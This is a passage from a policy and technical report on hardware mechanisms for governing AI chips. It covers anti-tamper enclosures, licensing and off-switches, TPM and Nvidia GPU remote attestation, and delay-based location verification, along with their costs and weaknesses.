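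Delay is still useful because chips lose value as they age. Suppose the value of a chip's computing halves every two years as better chips appear, and its owner retires it after five years. With *t* in years, the chip's value at time *t* is proportional to 2^(−*t*/2), so its total value from year *a* to year *b* is proportional to 2^(−*a*/2) − 2^(−*b*/2). This total is 0.82 for all five years, but only 0.32 if the chip is locked for the first two. A two-year delay would therefore deprive the holder of about 61 percent of the chip's value.

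That figure applies only to the chips that sat idle while the laboratory was looking for a method. Once the laboratory has a method, it can unlock the next shipment of the same model without waiting. Anti-tamper protection on chips therefore delays the laboratory once per design, unless the designer changes the protection in later production or each chip takes new work to unlock.

Chips could do better than weapons on the last condition. An adversary may need to open only one missile to learn the secret of all of them. If each AI chip has its own key, the holder has to repeat a physical attack on every chip. Suppose the attack takes a technician one day per chip and ruins one chip in ten. Unlocking a stock of 10,000 would destroy 1,000 chips and occupy 40 technicians for a year. That would be a nuisance for a smuggler, but a government could easily afford it. A firmware flaw would be far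 worse, because the holder could copy the attack to all 10,000 chips with almost no extra work or expense.

### Planning, price and the weakest product

GAO's finding about late additions also applies to AI chips. A company that decides on tamper protection after finishing a chip may need new masks and new tests, and for chips already in data centers the only options are firmware updates and external enclosures. The best time to require protection is before the designer settles the layout, and the regulator should expect to wait for the next generation of chips to get built-in protection.

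Chipmakers, however, can spread development costs over many more units. An $87 million development cost comes to $174,000 each for 500 missiles, but only $87 each for a million AI chips. The cost of materials and assembly per unit does not fall in the same way. The $3,372 per unit in GAO's table would add about 11 percent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, though the figure is more than 20 years old and nobody has said what kind of equipment it was for.

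A chip designer can also decide what to protect more easily than a missile program can, because only a few parts, such as the key and the startup code, are critical. But the designer has much the same incentive as the program managers GAO described to keep the list of protected parts short, since customers will not pay extra to be restricted. The regulator should therefore approve the list, including any claim that there is nothing to protect.

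The case of the two services suggests that the regulator also needs to check where else a designer has used the block of circuitry that guards the key. Companies reuse such blocks, so the one in an expensive accelerator might also appear in a cheap graphics card with no enclosure or sensors. An attacker could practice on dozens of the cheap cards before touching an accelerator. The regulator may therefore have to insist on a different block for restricted chips.

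Ordinary cybersecurity certification is not a substitute for anti-tamper protection. In 2008 one weapons program told GAO that meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of information security requirements should be enough to satisfy the anti-tamper policy. Defense officials acknowledged some overlap but said that meeting those requirements did not guarantee sufficient protection. A chip company could make the same mistake by relying on a certificate that covers only network attacks, when whoever holds the chip can also attack it physically with tools such as a drill and a microscope.

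### Whether secret tests can convince anyone else

The Pentagon's pre-export check would be fairly easy to copy for AI chips. The Commerce Department could refuse export licenses for a new chip until a team outside the company had tried to break its protection. The test would be needed once per design, not once per shipment, so a 60-day wait would be tolerable even for a company that releases new chips about once a year. The test would provide little information about chips after delivery, when the regulator would have to rely on remote reports or inspections.

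For export control, the test results could stay secret because the American government would be both the regulator and the party that needs convincing, as it is when it sells a missile. Foreign buyers would have to accept the seller's word that the protection does nothing else, as the Pentagon's customers already do.

A treaty with China could not rely on classified evaluations, because neither government would accept the other's. Each side would need to see the design, or at least watch people it trusts attack the hardware.

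Keeping the sensors' locations secret forces an attacker to ruin chips to find them. This helps a good deal when a country has bought 50 missiles and each costs millions of dollars. It helps much less for a commercial accelerator, because a laboratory can buy as many samples as it needs and publish what it finds.

Regulators could also publish the outcome of a test without the method. They might report that a team with a given budget and number of sample chips needed eleven months to extract a key. A treaty partner could then test that claim on its own samples, and the regulator would have a rough idea of when to require a new design. The Pentagon has not published such figures for any weapon, so after 27 years outsiders can't tell how long its protections would delay an attacker.

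## Usage limits and tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips

Anti-tamper protection on a missile mostly guards secrets, whereas on an AI chip it would mostly keep people from bypassing a rule, such as a cap on how much computing the chip may do before someone renews its permission. Engineers have proposed putting the check that enforces the rule in the chip's firmware, in a second processor inside a sealed enclosure, or in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip.

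### Offline licensing

The firmware version is the simplest. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed it for chips that already have secure boot and a small amount of memory that the holder cannot rewrite. Nvidia's H100 appears to have both, according to public documentation. The regulator signs each license, a small file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. A chip could also meter arithmetic operations, memory traffic or energy, as O'Gara and colleagues note, but Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time.

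Suppose chip 7041, in a Malaysian data center, runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The regulator sends its owner license 12, worth 4 × 10¹⁵ cycles, or about 31 days of continuous work. The chip checks that the license is for chip 7041, that 12 is higher than the last license number it used, that the allowance is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key in its firmware. It then records license 12 as used, so the owner cannot load it again, and starts counting down the cycles. After ten days it has used about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ cycles, with 2.7 × 10¹⁵ left. At zero it stops and checks for license 13.

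If a technician switches the server off for a repair on day ten, the owner loses the remaining balance, about three weeks of permitted use. This inconveniences honest owners, but it helps against smuggling because a chip has to be switched off for shipping and would need a new license on arrival.

Spare licenses weaken that protection. Owners will want a few in stock to avoid interruptions, and the regulator cannot cancel them because the chip accepts them without contacting anyone. A smuggler with three spares per chip could run the chips for another three months. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after receiving signed reports that the chips have used the old ones.

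The record of used licenses must also survive a restart. Petrie proposes storing it in microscopic fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore. However, he thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 60 spare fuses and burns one per license, monthly licenses could continue for five years, but daily licenses for only two months. A regulator who wants licenses short enough to react quickly may therefore need new hardware.

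The regulator's signing key must stay secret, since anyone with a copy could license every chip. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware must also stay secret, because a thief could use it to approve firmware with no license check. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which would make the theft of one regulator's key much less damaging. The chip's holder has neither key but controls the circuit board, the power supply and any external memory. Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, though such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

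The chip in Petrie's design stops computing when its license runs out. Ansari describes a RAND variant that would keep the chip running at 1 percent of its normal performance, so that the owner could diagnose the problem. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licenses to unlock some functions of their processors. But defeating an export lock might give a customer a banned supercomputer, a larger gain than the fee saved by defeating Intel's lock.

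### FlexHEG and the guarantee processor

A license of this kind can turn a chip on or off but cannot distinguish one use from another. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is meant to make that distinction. It would put a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the rest of the data center, and seal the processor and chip inside an enclosure. Purely cryptographic methods could in theory prove some of the same claims without new hardware, but they remain extremely expensive for AI, according to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

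Suppose two countries agree to limit the number of operations in any training run. Before a run, the developer declares which chips will work together. The chips' guarantee processors exchange encryption keys so only the declared chips can read the traffic. During the run, each processor examines the instructions and data passing through it and counts the operations. The processors combine their counts and sign a certificate that the total was below the limit, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. If the countries also wanted enforcement, the processors could block further work once the run reached the limit.

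The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the chip it supervises. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, so it can spot-check the results.

The key that signs the certificates has to stay secret. The chip's holder can reach the outside of the enclosure, the power and cooling connections, and the encrypted traffic. If sensors detect an attempt to get in, the enclosure erases its keys. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by burning fuses on it.

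The FlexHEG design would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That should reassure a foreign buyer somewhat. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever approves the updates could then stop every chip within about three months by withholding approval. The proposal would let a group of states share that power, which would make abuse by one government harder, but the group could still stop the chips.

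### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single guarantee processor gives attackers a single target, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout the AI chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data left or right, and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. The block generates a random number, the regulator signs a license for that number, and the block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance. An old license does not work because it contains the wrong number.

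To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose this takes 5,000 separate alterations, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruining the chip. The chance that the chip survives them all is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

This arithmetic does not apply to a design error shared by all the blocks, or to the theft of the regulator's key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block and using different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator must also avoid losing its keys, because no chip could get another license without them. Licenses would last for days so that a broken network connection would not immediately halt a data center, but a faulty block could still stop legitimate work.

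In the main version, the blocks contain only the regulator's public key, so the chip has no secret to steal. A buyer who feared a backdoor could take samples apart without learning how to unlock other chips. A FlexHEG enclosure would prevent this kind of inspection. But a block without a secret cannot sign anything, so it can restrict a chip but cannot prove where the chip is or what it has computed.

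Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight, because defenses against electrical interference and against attackers who measure power use also take up space. Even if each block were three times as large, together they would occupy only about 1.5 percent of the chip. The engineering work of fitting thousands of blocks into a layout without slowing the chip may be a greater burden than the space they take up.

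### How ready the designs are

In April 2026, Ansari rated FlexHEG, hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches as plausible ideas that still lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the better rating of "near-term" to licensing that builds on existing commercial security features, but not for use against a state with physical access to the chips. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop and could be in use within a year.

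Hardware changes take much longer to have an effect because old chips remain in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they favor parts that someone other than the chipmaker could add to existing servers. One candidate is the network card, which data center operators can already replace with their own.

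### Why certified security modules are easier to seal

Sealed devices that erase their secrets when tampered with already exist. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which organizations such as banks use to store keys and sign transactions. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the standard's highest rating, Level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an attack on an older IBM module succeeded. These modules are small and use little power, so a manufacturer can fully enclose one in a mesh of fine conductors and run the sensors from a battery.

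Nvidia's B200 AI accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to leave the enclosure. If the security barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Some of the Pentagon's coatings made weapons malfunction, so the protection for AI chips would also need testing together with the equipment it covers.

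Repair is a problem because technicians should not open the enclosure once it is sealed. Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but a rack has more parts that can fail. If each GPU has a 1 percent chance per year of needing hands-on repair, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 48 percent chance of getting through the year unopened. The operator could install spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place. That works fairly well in Nvidia's 72-GPU system, where the chips connect through central switches, but less well in the grid that Google uses for its own AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

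A security module exchanges short messages, while AI chips exchange huge amounts of data with their memory and with one another. Any of this traffic that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne give rough estimates of what that would take on an H100:

| Connection | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| To its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
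| To neighboring GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| To the broader network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Enclosing the chip and its memory together avoids the heaviest encryption load. Placing the guarantee processor on the network card reduces the load further, but most traffic between neighboring GPUs does not pass through the card. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the load in all three cases.

The number of chips also makes false alarms expensive. Suppose each chip has its own enclosure, and one enclosure in 1,000 gives a false alarm each year and disables its chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At the same rate, false alarms would disable about 20,000 of them a year, worth roughly $600 million at $30,000 each.

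An enclosure could derive its key from its electrical properties, which vary slightly between units, so it would not need battery power during shipping. Cutting the wall would change those properties and destroy the key. But generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Another limitation is that losing the key would disable the chip only if the chip needed something encrypted with it, such as its firmware. Anyone who obtained an unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it to revive every opened chip of that model.

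AI companies may pay for some of this development to protect their own models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on accelerators that hold valuable models, because the data is unencrypted while the chip computes with it. But the owner of those chips wants the enclosure to work, so the same product would need much harsher testing before a regulator could rely on it to stop the owner from tampering.

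### How much protection is enough

Much of the case for restraint comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing. Ansari cites a warning by Heim and two colleagues that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and reinforce existing power imbalances. A larger group including Heim called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Heim also points out that cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and can suspend accounts. That is a good reason to use cloud companies first in domestic regulation, where they stand between the government and the user, but it does not help against a smuggler who owns the chips.

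Others object on commercial grounds. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that such features would make American chips less competitive, partly because users would fear that the US government could shut down their chips. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, so mandatory licensing would probably need separate legislation.

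The FlexHEG proposal demands much more of the hardware because it is intended for treaties between rivals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for a fully open design that can resist tampering even by states. No existing enclosure is known to meet both conditions. The makers of Level 4 modules publish little about their defenses, and Petrie and Aarne note that hardware security commonly relies on such secrecy, which an open design would give up. Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot say what each additional device would cost to open. The wider FlexHEG proposal acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security.

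Tamper evidence combined with inspection is a less demanding alternative. Petrie and Aarne accept it for claims about past use. Ansari favors it even for treaties and adds that altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible for a state. This argument is convincing for a chip with thousands of separate locks, but much less so for one that a technician could unlock in a day.

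Inspectors can check seals without destroying the chips, which is a large advantage over searching for hidden circuits. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for altered circuits. Checking 299 chips at random would probably expose a holder who had opened 1 percent of the chips, but not one who had opened only ten out of 100,000. The verification system should therefore accept each key as evidence only about its own chip, so that a holder cannot use ten stolen keys to conceal the work of thousands of chips. Inspectors also have to recognize a broken seal, and people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals.

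It may also be possible to leave the chips unenclosed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every data connection into or out of a cluster and recording a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint in a facility that keeps the data confidential. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors. The paper puts the expected cost of a demonstration device at about that of a small engineering team for a few months. The method still depends on finding every connection, but cables are easier for people to check than transistors.

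Inspection and external taps work only at sites that the verifier knows about and can enter. Smuggled chips are outside those sites, so the case for locks is stronger in export control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware restrictions as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and to supplement inspections by export officers. Even an imperfect lock would help, provided that unlocking one chip did not unlock them all.

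The hardest case is still a treaty partner that openly expels the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to an entire facility as the last resort, but the government that controls the site could turn it back on. Petrie and Aarne say that guaranteeing how chips will be used in the future therefore requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Until such an enclosure has survived serious attempts by a well-funded laboratory to defeat it, treaty partners should assume that a government that expels inspectors will eventually get its chips working again.

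## Remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules in government computers

An enclosure can protect a chip's secret key, but a distant verifier still needs a way to use that key to check the chip. Government computers have had such a mechanism for years. Most modern ones contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds secret keys and records which software the computer has loaded. The TPM can be a separate chip on the main board or part of the main processor. On request, it signs the record, and the computer sends the signed record to the verifier as a remote attestation.

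### Recording each step of the boot

A computer starts by running a chain of programs, each of which loads the next. In a measured boot, each program first computes a hash of the next one, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. It sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM, which uses it to update a register:

new = hash(old, measurement)

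The TPM hashes the register's old value together with the measurement and keeps only the result. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register, and only a restart clears it.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows the effect. Instead of a real hash, it multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The computer loads its firmware, then a boot loader (the program that finds and starts the operating system), and then the core of the operating system. In the last column, someone has changed the boot loader, so its measurement is 88 instead of 87.

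| Step | Normal measurement | Register after a normal boot step | Register with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 87 | 859 | 860 |
| Operating system | 655 | 284 | 315 |

The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, so the altered boot loader can't prevent its own measurement from being recorded. But it could report a false measurement of the operating system. Reporting 624 instead of 655 would bring the toy register to its normal final value of 284. Real TPMs prevent this by using a hash function for which nobody knows a feasible way to find such a number.

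The weak point is the first program in the chain, which is part of the computer's root of trust. An attacker who replaced it could make it report normal measurements for everything, so the measurements are only as trustworthy as this starting point. Embedded Computing Design's *Add Trust to Your Supply Chain* points out that the computer's manufacturer provides it.

Measured boot also differs from secure boot, which blocks unsigned firmware from running. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes a TPM as "an observer by design". The TPM records a malicious program without stopping it, so a person or another program has to act on the record.

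### The challenge and the reply

The TPM's manufacturer gives each module a secret endorsement key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The endorsement key cannot sign reports, so the organization that receives the computer has the TPM create a second key to sign them. Before accepting the second key, the organization encrypts a secret code so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. If the TPM returns the correct code, the second key belongs to a genuine TPM.

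To check the computer later, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number together with its register values, and the computer returns the signed reply with a log of every measurement. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then repeats the register calculation with the measurements in the log. If someone has falsified the log, the result won't match the signed register values, so the log needs no protection.

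Finally, the verifier compares each measurement with a list of reference values, which are the hashes of approved programs. In the example above, 88 is not on the list, which shows that the boot loader was the problem.

The reply covers only what the computer measured, usually during startup, so a hacker who later broke into a running program might leave no trace in the registers. NSA lists continuous monitoring as a use of TPMs that still depends on future products.

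### What the Pentagon requires and what it uses

The Department of Defense began requiring TPMs before it had decided how to use them. Its *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction that covers everything from servers to smartphones, requires new computers to include a TPM where the department's security configuration rules call for one and the technology is available. The TPM must be turned on when the computer arrives, and anyone who buys a computer without an available TPM must justify this in writing. The instruction gives "emerging" product capabilities as a reason for the requirement and directs the NSA to identify uses. It is still on the department's list of current instructions in 2026, with no changes since 2019.

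The NSA's guidance on those uses came out in November 2024, more than ten years after the instruction. The configuration rules require only two of the uses it describes, protecting users' login credentials and protecting stored data. For stored data, the TPM can withhold the key to an encrypted disk until its registers contain the expected values. If a thief changes a stolen laptop's boot loader, the disk stays locked. This is a good use of measured boot, but the check happens inside the laptop and gives a remote verifier no information.

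Attestation is an optional use of TPMs. NSA says that an organization complies even if it buys TPMs and does nothing with them, because "DoD only requires organizations to purchase devices that include TPMs". It explains that some further uses could reduce the availability of computers for missions to an unacceptable degree. If attestation raises a false alarm that locks an officer out of a command system, it may do more harm than the malware it was meant to catch.

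The products were also incomplete. Some security software could detect unexpected changes in boot measurements, but no commercial system combined attestation with reference values and automatic decisions about network access. The closest was the NSA's open-source project, Host Integrity at Runtime and Startup (HIRS), which could report changes to an administrator but could not itself block a computer. Few manufacturers published reference values, so administrators had to judge whether an unfamiliar measurement was harmless.

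The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many computers it checks by attestation. The NSA's description suggests that in 2024 the number was small compared with the number of TPMs installed. Products may have improved since then, but a decade of compulsory purchases did not produce routine attestation on its own. An AI chip rule that only required manufacturers to include an attestation feature could have the same result. The rule would also need to specify who sends the challenges, how often, and what happens after a failed check.

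According to NSA advice on buying computers, most business laptops and desktops come with a TPM, but on servers, where AI chips are mostly used, it is typically an extra that the buyer has to specify. A buyer who wanted to avoid governance could leave such an option off the order.

### Checking computers on delivery

The Pentagon's requirement covers the finished computer, but someone may have replaced a part during delivery. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown et al., 2022) describes a prototype that NIST built with Dell, HP, Intel, the NSA and others to detect such replacements.

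In the prototype, the manufacturer makes a signed list of the computer's components and links it to the computer's TPM. When a laptop arrives, an administrator can start it from a temporary operating system, run a program that identifies its components, and compare them with the list. If the memory's serial number doesn't match the list, someone has replaced the memory or made a mistake at the factory. The administrator can repeat the check while the laptop is in use. Buyers can also write their own lists, which is useful after a legitimate upgrade.

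The method should catch many careless substitutions. It is much less likely to catch a part with altered circuits that reports the expected serial number, because the program relies largely on what parts report about themselves.

Reference values were also a problem here. The NIST team tested Seagate hard drives that could sign reports about their own firmware. The signatures showed that the reports came from genuine drives, but the team still needed to know which firmware hashes were good. The team received those values directly, and the developers built them into the checking tool. That works for three drives in a laboratory, but for millions of AI chips, the manufacturer would need to publish the values promptly with every firmware release.

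Boyens and colleagues note that some of the software was proof-of-concept code that nobody had commercialized, that the project did not cover changes to the operating system, and that the tests did not include a red team trying to defeat the checks. The prototype is good evidence that cooperative companies can make the parts work together, but it provides little evidence about whether the checks would work against a hostile holder.

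### From an air base to a foreign data center

Attestation suits the Pentagon because it owns the computers, can decide which software counts as approved, and wants accurate reports. If one of 1,000 servers at an air base fails a check, for example, a technician can walk over to it, reinstall the software and test it again. Apart from a spy or an employee hiding a mistake, nobody on the base gains from a false report.

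Suppose the base now rents its servers from an American cloud company. Its technicians can no longer examine the machines on delivery or make their own lists of parts. Some cloud companies also provide TPMs that exist only in software, which NSA says do not meet the Pentagon's requirement unless they are linked to security hardware. Attestation still works fairly well, because the cloud company wants to keep its customer and the contract can require physical TPMs and regular reports.

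The Air Force also loses control over the reference values when it verifies from outside. On its own base, it could test an urgent firmware fix on one server and approve the new hashes itself. If the cloud company installs the fix on Monday and the manufacturer publishes the hashes on Thursday, the Air Force must either treat every updated server as suspect for three days or allow a grace period, during which someone could run forbidden firmware undetected.

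An operator that wants to deceive the verifier can do so even if the signatures are sound, because it decides which computers answer the verifier's challenges. It can do forbidden work on machines it never registered, or restart a registered machine with approved software when it expects a challenge. Frequent, unpredictable challenges would make restarting impractical, but they would not reveal unregistered machines, so the verifier also needs a reliable record of every chip sold.

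Missing responses also become hard to interpret. Suppose an operator has registered 100,000 chips and 0.5% of them, or 500, are out of service on a typical day. If the operator secretly sold 200 chips and reported them as broken, 700 would fail to respond, and the regulator might mistake the increase for ordinary breakdowns. The regulator could require the operator to show an inspector any chip that had not responded for, say, 60 days. Attestation would identify the chips to inspect, but an inspector would still have to visit.

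The last change is to move the building to a country whose government supports the operator. The guards now keep the verifier away from the servers, and the operator can open the hardware at leisure without being punished by a local court. With every condition changed, the verifier can rely only on the hardware's physical protection. TPMs offer some resistance, but the NSA warns that separate modules are generally more exposed to physical eavesdropping than those built into a processor.

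### Attestation on current AI accelerators

Nvidia's data center GPUs already perform attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a cloud company's machines process it. The customer is the verifier. Before sending a valuable AI model to a rented GPU, the customer wants to know that the GPU is genuine and that the cloud company cannot read the GPU's memory.

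*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces remote attestation on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Nvidia issues a certificate for the secret key that it fuses into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. Changing the measured firmware would therefore change the signing key.

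The customer's software first checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU to Nvidia's root certificate, and queries an Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then requests the report, which has room for 64 measurements, and downloads the corresponding reference values from another Nvidia service. If every measurement matches, the customer can allow the GPU to start confidential work.

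Customers can run these checks themselves or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Either way, they depend on Nvidia much more than the Pentagon depends on a TPM maker:

| | Pentagon computer with a TPM | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the factory key | The TPM's maker | Nvidia |
| Where the signing key comes from | The TPM creates it when the organization sets up the computer | The GPU derives it from the factory key and its firmware |
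| Who supplies the reference values | The manufacturer, or the organization itself | Nvidia |
| Who can revoke a device's standing | The organization, on its own network | Nvidia |
| Who wants the answer | The owner | Usually a customer renting the GPU |

Nvidia can decide which chips and firmware pass attestation without knowing a GPU's secret key, because it has the authority to sign certificates and reference values. A separate concern is that someone may have copied the secret keys while loading them at the factory.

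Checking the GPU also depends on the server's main processor. On the newer Blackwell generation, a complete check combines a report from an Intel processor with one from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Only Nvidia's service checks the GPU, so the customer does not get a second check of the AI chip, even though Intel's documentation describes its own service and Nvidia's as two independent verifiers.

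Nvidia's central role is convenient for an American regulator, because Nvidia is subject to American law and could run the checks on the regulator's behalf. It already collects some of the necessary data, namely the internet addresses and unique identities of GPUs that use its attestation service. However, an internet address is weak evidence of location, because it is easy to route traffic through another country. Timing the replies could provide better evidence.

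The technology is already available in China. Nvidia's release notes list the H20 and H800, which it designed for the Chinese market, among the GPUs that support confidential computing. Alibaba Cloud publishes instructions for setting up confidential-computing servers in its Beijing region. Chinese companies may therefore be willing to use attestation to protect their own data, but they might not accept it if the US government were the verifier.

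A Chinese official would also have good technical reasons for doubt. Most of the code is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the system works from patents, public code and their own experiments. They scanned about 4 million addresses through which a server's main processor can reach the H100's control settings, and 1,042 of them still returned data with confidential mode on. They asked Nvidia what these addresses do and why the GPU needs them. The explanation may well be innocent, but an outsider cannot tell from an attestation report, which shows only that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved.

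### What a GPU report leaves out

The reports contain limited information. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists items such as the driver version, whether the random number matched, and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values. None of these would show a regulator whether the GPU was training a large model or answering customers' questions. An owner can also leave confidential mode off and use the GPU normally, so a chip that fails the check can still compute.

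*PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to extend attestation to properties of large generative models and the operations performed on them. This is much closer to what a treaty on AI development would need, because the two sides would be arguing about models and training runs, not driver versions. However, the design assumes that the H100's hardware can be trusted and does not cover physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. A cloud customer might accept those limits, but they would leave a treaty partner exposed to the main ways the other side could cheat.

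### The limit of physical access

In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the confidential-computing protections of current Intel and AMD processors, and so undermine the attestation of Nvidia GPUs that rely on them. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also said its products were not meant to withstand attackers with physical access.

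This position is defensible for a commercial product. Cloud companies guard their buildings, and their customers mostly worry about hackers and about administrators who misuse their software access. Stronger physical protection would make every server more expensive to stop a rare attack. But this position leaves out the chip holder, who is the main attacker in AI governance.

Nvidia's threat model is somewhat broader, according to Gu and colleagues. It includes an operator who unplugs GPUs, moves them between customers or interferes with the traffic to them. It excludes more sophisticated attacks on the chip package, which are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The risk of losing a chip would deter someone with one GPU much more than someone with thousands.

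Attestation is still useful against holders who are unable or unwilling to attack the hardware physically, probably including many ordinary smugglers and most companies that fear losing their supply of chips. When the holder is a government laboratory, a valid report from existing hardware should be given little weight unless inspectors can also check the machine for tampering. The regulator should select some machines for inspection at random, including ones with perfect reports. If it inspected only machines that failed their checks, a holder who had learned to forge reports could avoid inspection.

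## Location verification for exported AI chips

A valid attestation report identifies a chip and its firmware, but it would be the same whether the chip was in Shenzhen or Singapore. Location verification also times the chip's response, which limits how far away the chip can be. It is the on-chip governance mechanism closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, and Nvidia has announced that it will require a version of it from some foreign customers.

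Under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which is no longer in effect, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered an authorization to foreign data center operators who could verify that their chips had not left the intended country. BIS, which administers export controls, named delay-based location checks as one possible method, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

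### What a fast reply proves

A location check times the chip's signed reply to a landmark, a server at a known place. For each millisecond of round-trip time, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers from the landmark if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit is about 100 kilometers in glass fiber, where light travels about a third more slowly.

Southern Hainan is roughly 1,970 kilometers from Singapore, closer than any other Chinese territory except China's outposts in the South China Sea. A chip that replies within 13 milliseconds is at most 1,950 kilometers from Singapore, so it cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

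| Reply reaches Singapore within | Farthest the chip can be, vacuum speed | Farthest the chip can be, fiber speed | Places ruled out at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Thailand, Vietnam and China |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km | Hainan and mainland China |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Beijing, but not southern China |
| 60 ms | 9,000 km | 6,000 km | No part of China |

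The vacuum figure is the safe one because a radio link is faster than glass fiber. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than either, since it takes indirect routes and waits at busy junctions. Using typical internet speeds would give a regulator tighter limits, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary could reply faster than the regulator expects by using dark fiber, which is private cable that carries nobody else's traffic.

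Suppose the regulator finds that normal traffic in the region covers 60 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time, and therefore treats a 20-millisecond reply as coming from 1,200 kilometers away. A chip on Hainan could reply over a nearly straight private cable in just under 20 milliseconds and pass, but it would fail the 13-millisecond limit whatever cable it used.

Landmarks have to be closer together near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a chip there would need to reply to a local landmark within about 0.9 milliseconds. That limit includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, so a chip that took a millisecond to sign would fail even if it were right beside the landmark. The regulator could subtract the usual signing time, but that would help a cheater who had found a way to sign faster.

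Several landmarks can narrow the location further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a firmware update may be enough to add location verification to existing chips.

### Slow replies and copied keys

The test can show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside, because a reply can be slow for reasons other than distance. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds may come from a chip in Beijing or from one in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection. The holder can also delay replies on purpose.

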